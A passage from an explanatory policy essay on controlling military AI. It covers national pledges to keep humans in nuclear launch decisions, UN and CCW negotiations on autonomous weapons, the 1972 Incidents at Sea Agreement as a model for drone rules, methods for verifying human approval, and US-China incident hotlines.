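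Kimball wants "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use until a person approved it. He also wants AI that helps with early warning to stay physically disconnected from the authority to launch. Physical separation is a good limit because no software update can bypass it. But it wouldn't stop a mistaken AI assessment from reaching the president in a briefing, and a rival has no way to check that the separation exists.

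### What the nuclear states have promised

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland earlier that year, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

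The Lima accord covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes it much narrower than the agreement the newspaper describes, to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Software could detect an apparent attack, assess it and draw up a list of strikes, and a president who took three minutes to pick one would still be complying with the accord.

Seven of the nine nuclear states have made some statement of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects them.

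| State | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| Britain and France (2022) | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| Russia (2026) | "Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" |
| China (2025) | "All relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
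| India (2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan (undated) | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The American, British and French promises go further than the Lima sentence because they cover "informing" a decision, which includes the warnings and analysis that come before it. But it isn't clear what would break them. One could argue that an officer who reads out a computer's summary is a human in the loop, and that the officers in the Soviet Perimeter bunker were too. Russia objects to putting phrases like "meaningful human control" into agreements because international law doesn't define them, which is a fair objection even though it is convenient for Russia. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear states have no agreed definitions, and the major ones are not discussing how to enforce the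 principle.

Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. North Korea's absence matters more, because Horowitz thinks it is among the states most likely to be tempted to automate a launch.

The nuclear states are much less willing to accept a commitment written by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that nuclear states maintain human control and oversight of their nuclear command systems (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Six of the nine countries that voted against have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

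The resolution that the first four voted against, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is close to their own policy, but it covers the whole command system and not just the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear states to publish their policies, and calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government could object to any of this without planning to automate anything, so the vote is weak evidence of bad faith. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding.

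In December 2026, 75 states called for the same human control at a review of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

### Two more years in Geneva

Rules for conventional weapons are harder to agree on, because speed matters more and a single mistake does less damage. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. Kimball notes that the original draft included human control over nuclear weapons but the current version doesn't. He says the effort has stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants to adopt autonomous weapons faster.

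Governments can discuss military AI in several forums. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026 as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The General Assembly had voted for the exchange by 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia against. Kimball calls the outcome of the exchange inconclusive. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held its first global conference on AI, security and ethics in March 2025. Such meetings let officials and engineers get to know each other, which could help in a crisis, but the meetings can't commit governments to anything.

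The talks closest to a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). A review conference then had to decide what to do with the text.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted finished by the end of 2026. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" that leaves a treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had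 called for negotiations a month earlier. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block what the other 127 want. Activists accused Russia and the United States of doing so.

Even a strong treaty might do little to control escalation, because the campaign for one is mostly about protecting civilians. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would not affect two fleets of drones shooting at each other. Its other proposed ban, on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, is more relevant to escalation, but tests can't show whether a drone will behave predictably against an enemy's secret software.

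### What two navies agreed in 1972

An agreement about behaviour may be a better model than a ban. In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, cutting across each other's paths and pointing guns. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

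The agreement required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, but it did not limit the size of either fleet. Crews would use agreed signals to say what they were doing, and each side would give notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. Officers from both navies would meet every year to go through the complaints.

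Serious incidents became less common. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean without fighting. Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain some of this, but the navies kept using the agreement in the 1980s, when relations were bad again.

It helped that naval officers ran the meetings, mostly out of public view, and that both countries had expensive ships to lose. The rules were also easy to check. A captain could see a gun turn towards him and photograph it, so the agreement needed no inspectors. The agreement did not stop deliberate acts, however. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

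Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. For the strait, its rules might require drones to stay 500 metres from any crewed ship, never point a targeting radar at one, and broadcast a signal identifying themselves as uncrewed. Each navy would warn the other before testing a new swarm nearby. Once a year, officers would compare recordings of close encounters. Neither navy would have to show the other its code, because a drone that came within 500 metres would have broken the rule whatever its software was meant to do.

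The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement left the exact distance between ships to the captains' judgement. Software needs a specific distance, and the two navies would argue about it, since the one with longer-range weapons could more easily accept a larger one. A bigger problem is that the agreement was for navies at peace. Once the drones are shooting each other down, a ban on aiming at each other no longer restrains them. But the rule about crewed ships could survive, because it is the "drones only" limit written down in advance, with a distance attached.

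### Checking for a person

Older arms control mostly limited things that could be counted. Kimball proposes freezing the number of nuclear launchers partly because satellites could check it, and launchers take a long time to build. A requirement that drones wait for an officer's approval would be harder to check, because a drone that waits looks exactly like one that doesn't. An inspector could read the drone's code, but the navy could replace it the next day. Visiting the control room wouldn't help either, because the inspector would see an officer at a screen but couldn't tell whether the drones needed his approval.

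The timing of a shot gives some evidence of whether a person approved it. If a drone fires a fifth of a second after a new target appears, nobody approved that shot. A slow shot doesn't prove that someone did, because software can be made to wait. But a navy that slowed its software to avoid being caught would lose the speed it was cheating to get.

Evidence like this could help even if it isn't conclusive. In the version of the delegation game where trust matters, a government keeps human approval only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 50% sure at first and can run a test that catches 60% of cheats and never flags an honest rival. If the test finds nothing, its confidence rises to about 71% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)), just above the two-thirds it needs.

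Peacetime tests can give confidence only about how a rival behaves now. The rival could keep a delay in its software for years and remove it on the first day of a war. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a human will be in the loop during a war, and no method of inspection seems likely to fix this.

Logs could help after an incident. Each drone would record what it detected, what it did and whose electronic key approved the shot. Every record would include a short code calculated from all the records before it, so changing an old record would change every later code. Each navy could send its latest code to a neutral country every few minutes. The code would reveal nothing about the records, but if a navy rewrote them after an incident, they would no longer match the code it had sent.

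This would show that nobody had altered the log afterwards, but not that the log was accurate when the drone recorded it, or that the navy had no other drones without logs. An officer's key proves only that somebody used it, and even the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza would have produced a complete set of approvals. Opening the log would also reveal something to the enemy about how the drone's sensors work, so a navy would probably show a neutral country only the few minutes around the incident.

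The most convincing reply to the verification problem is that some limits are worth having even if the rival cheats. A government that keeps its software separate from its nuclear weapons is safer from its own mistakes whatever the rival does. A cap on automatic counterattacks offers some of the same protection. Self-interest is a less reliable reason to keep these limits in a losing war, when the commander who most needs them also has the strongest reason to switch them off.

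### Who calls whom

In the earlier example, a drone kills six sailors on a patrol boat in the strait. The drone's government may not have ordered the attack and may want to say so quickly.

The United States and China might one day have a channel for this. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council confirmed one "for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements and explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still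 describing a channel that the two governments were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly have other accidents in mind, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. This plan is sensible but slow, and a government can't warn its rival about an incident it hasn't heard of yet.

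In the patrol boat case, the two navies would need a much more direct line of communication. The duty officer at one naval headquarters should be able to call the duty officer at the other without waiting for a minister. He could say that nobody had authorised the shot, that all his drones were holding fire, and that they were pulling back 20 kilometres. The other navy would have no reason to believe that the shot was unauthorised, but it could check the withdrawal on its own radar. At 120 km/h, the withdrawal would take 10 minutes. A government that had sunk the boat on purpose would be reluctant to give up the strait immediately afterwards, so the withdrawal would be better evidence that the sinking was unintended than anything the officer could say. His navy could send the log that evening and name any officers at fault within days, rather than the five months India took in 2022.

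Whether the call helps also depends on the limits built into the weapons. If the call takes 5 minutes to place and the drones have no such limits, the drones may already have sunk more boats or run out of other drones to shoot.

In a crisis, the other side may not answer a hotline. China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries had resumed high-level military contacts by the time Biden and Xi met in Lima, but some channels had been unavailable during the kind of tension they were meant for. Chinese officials have long suspected that hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, much as better brakes encourage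 Jervis's drivers to take more risks. A navy that can't get through can still order its drones to withdraw, and the other side will see this on radar.
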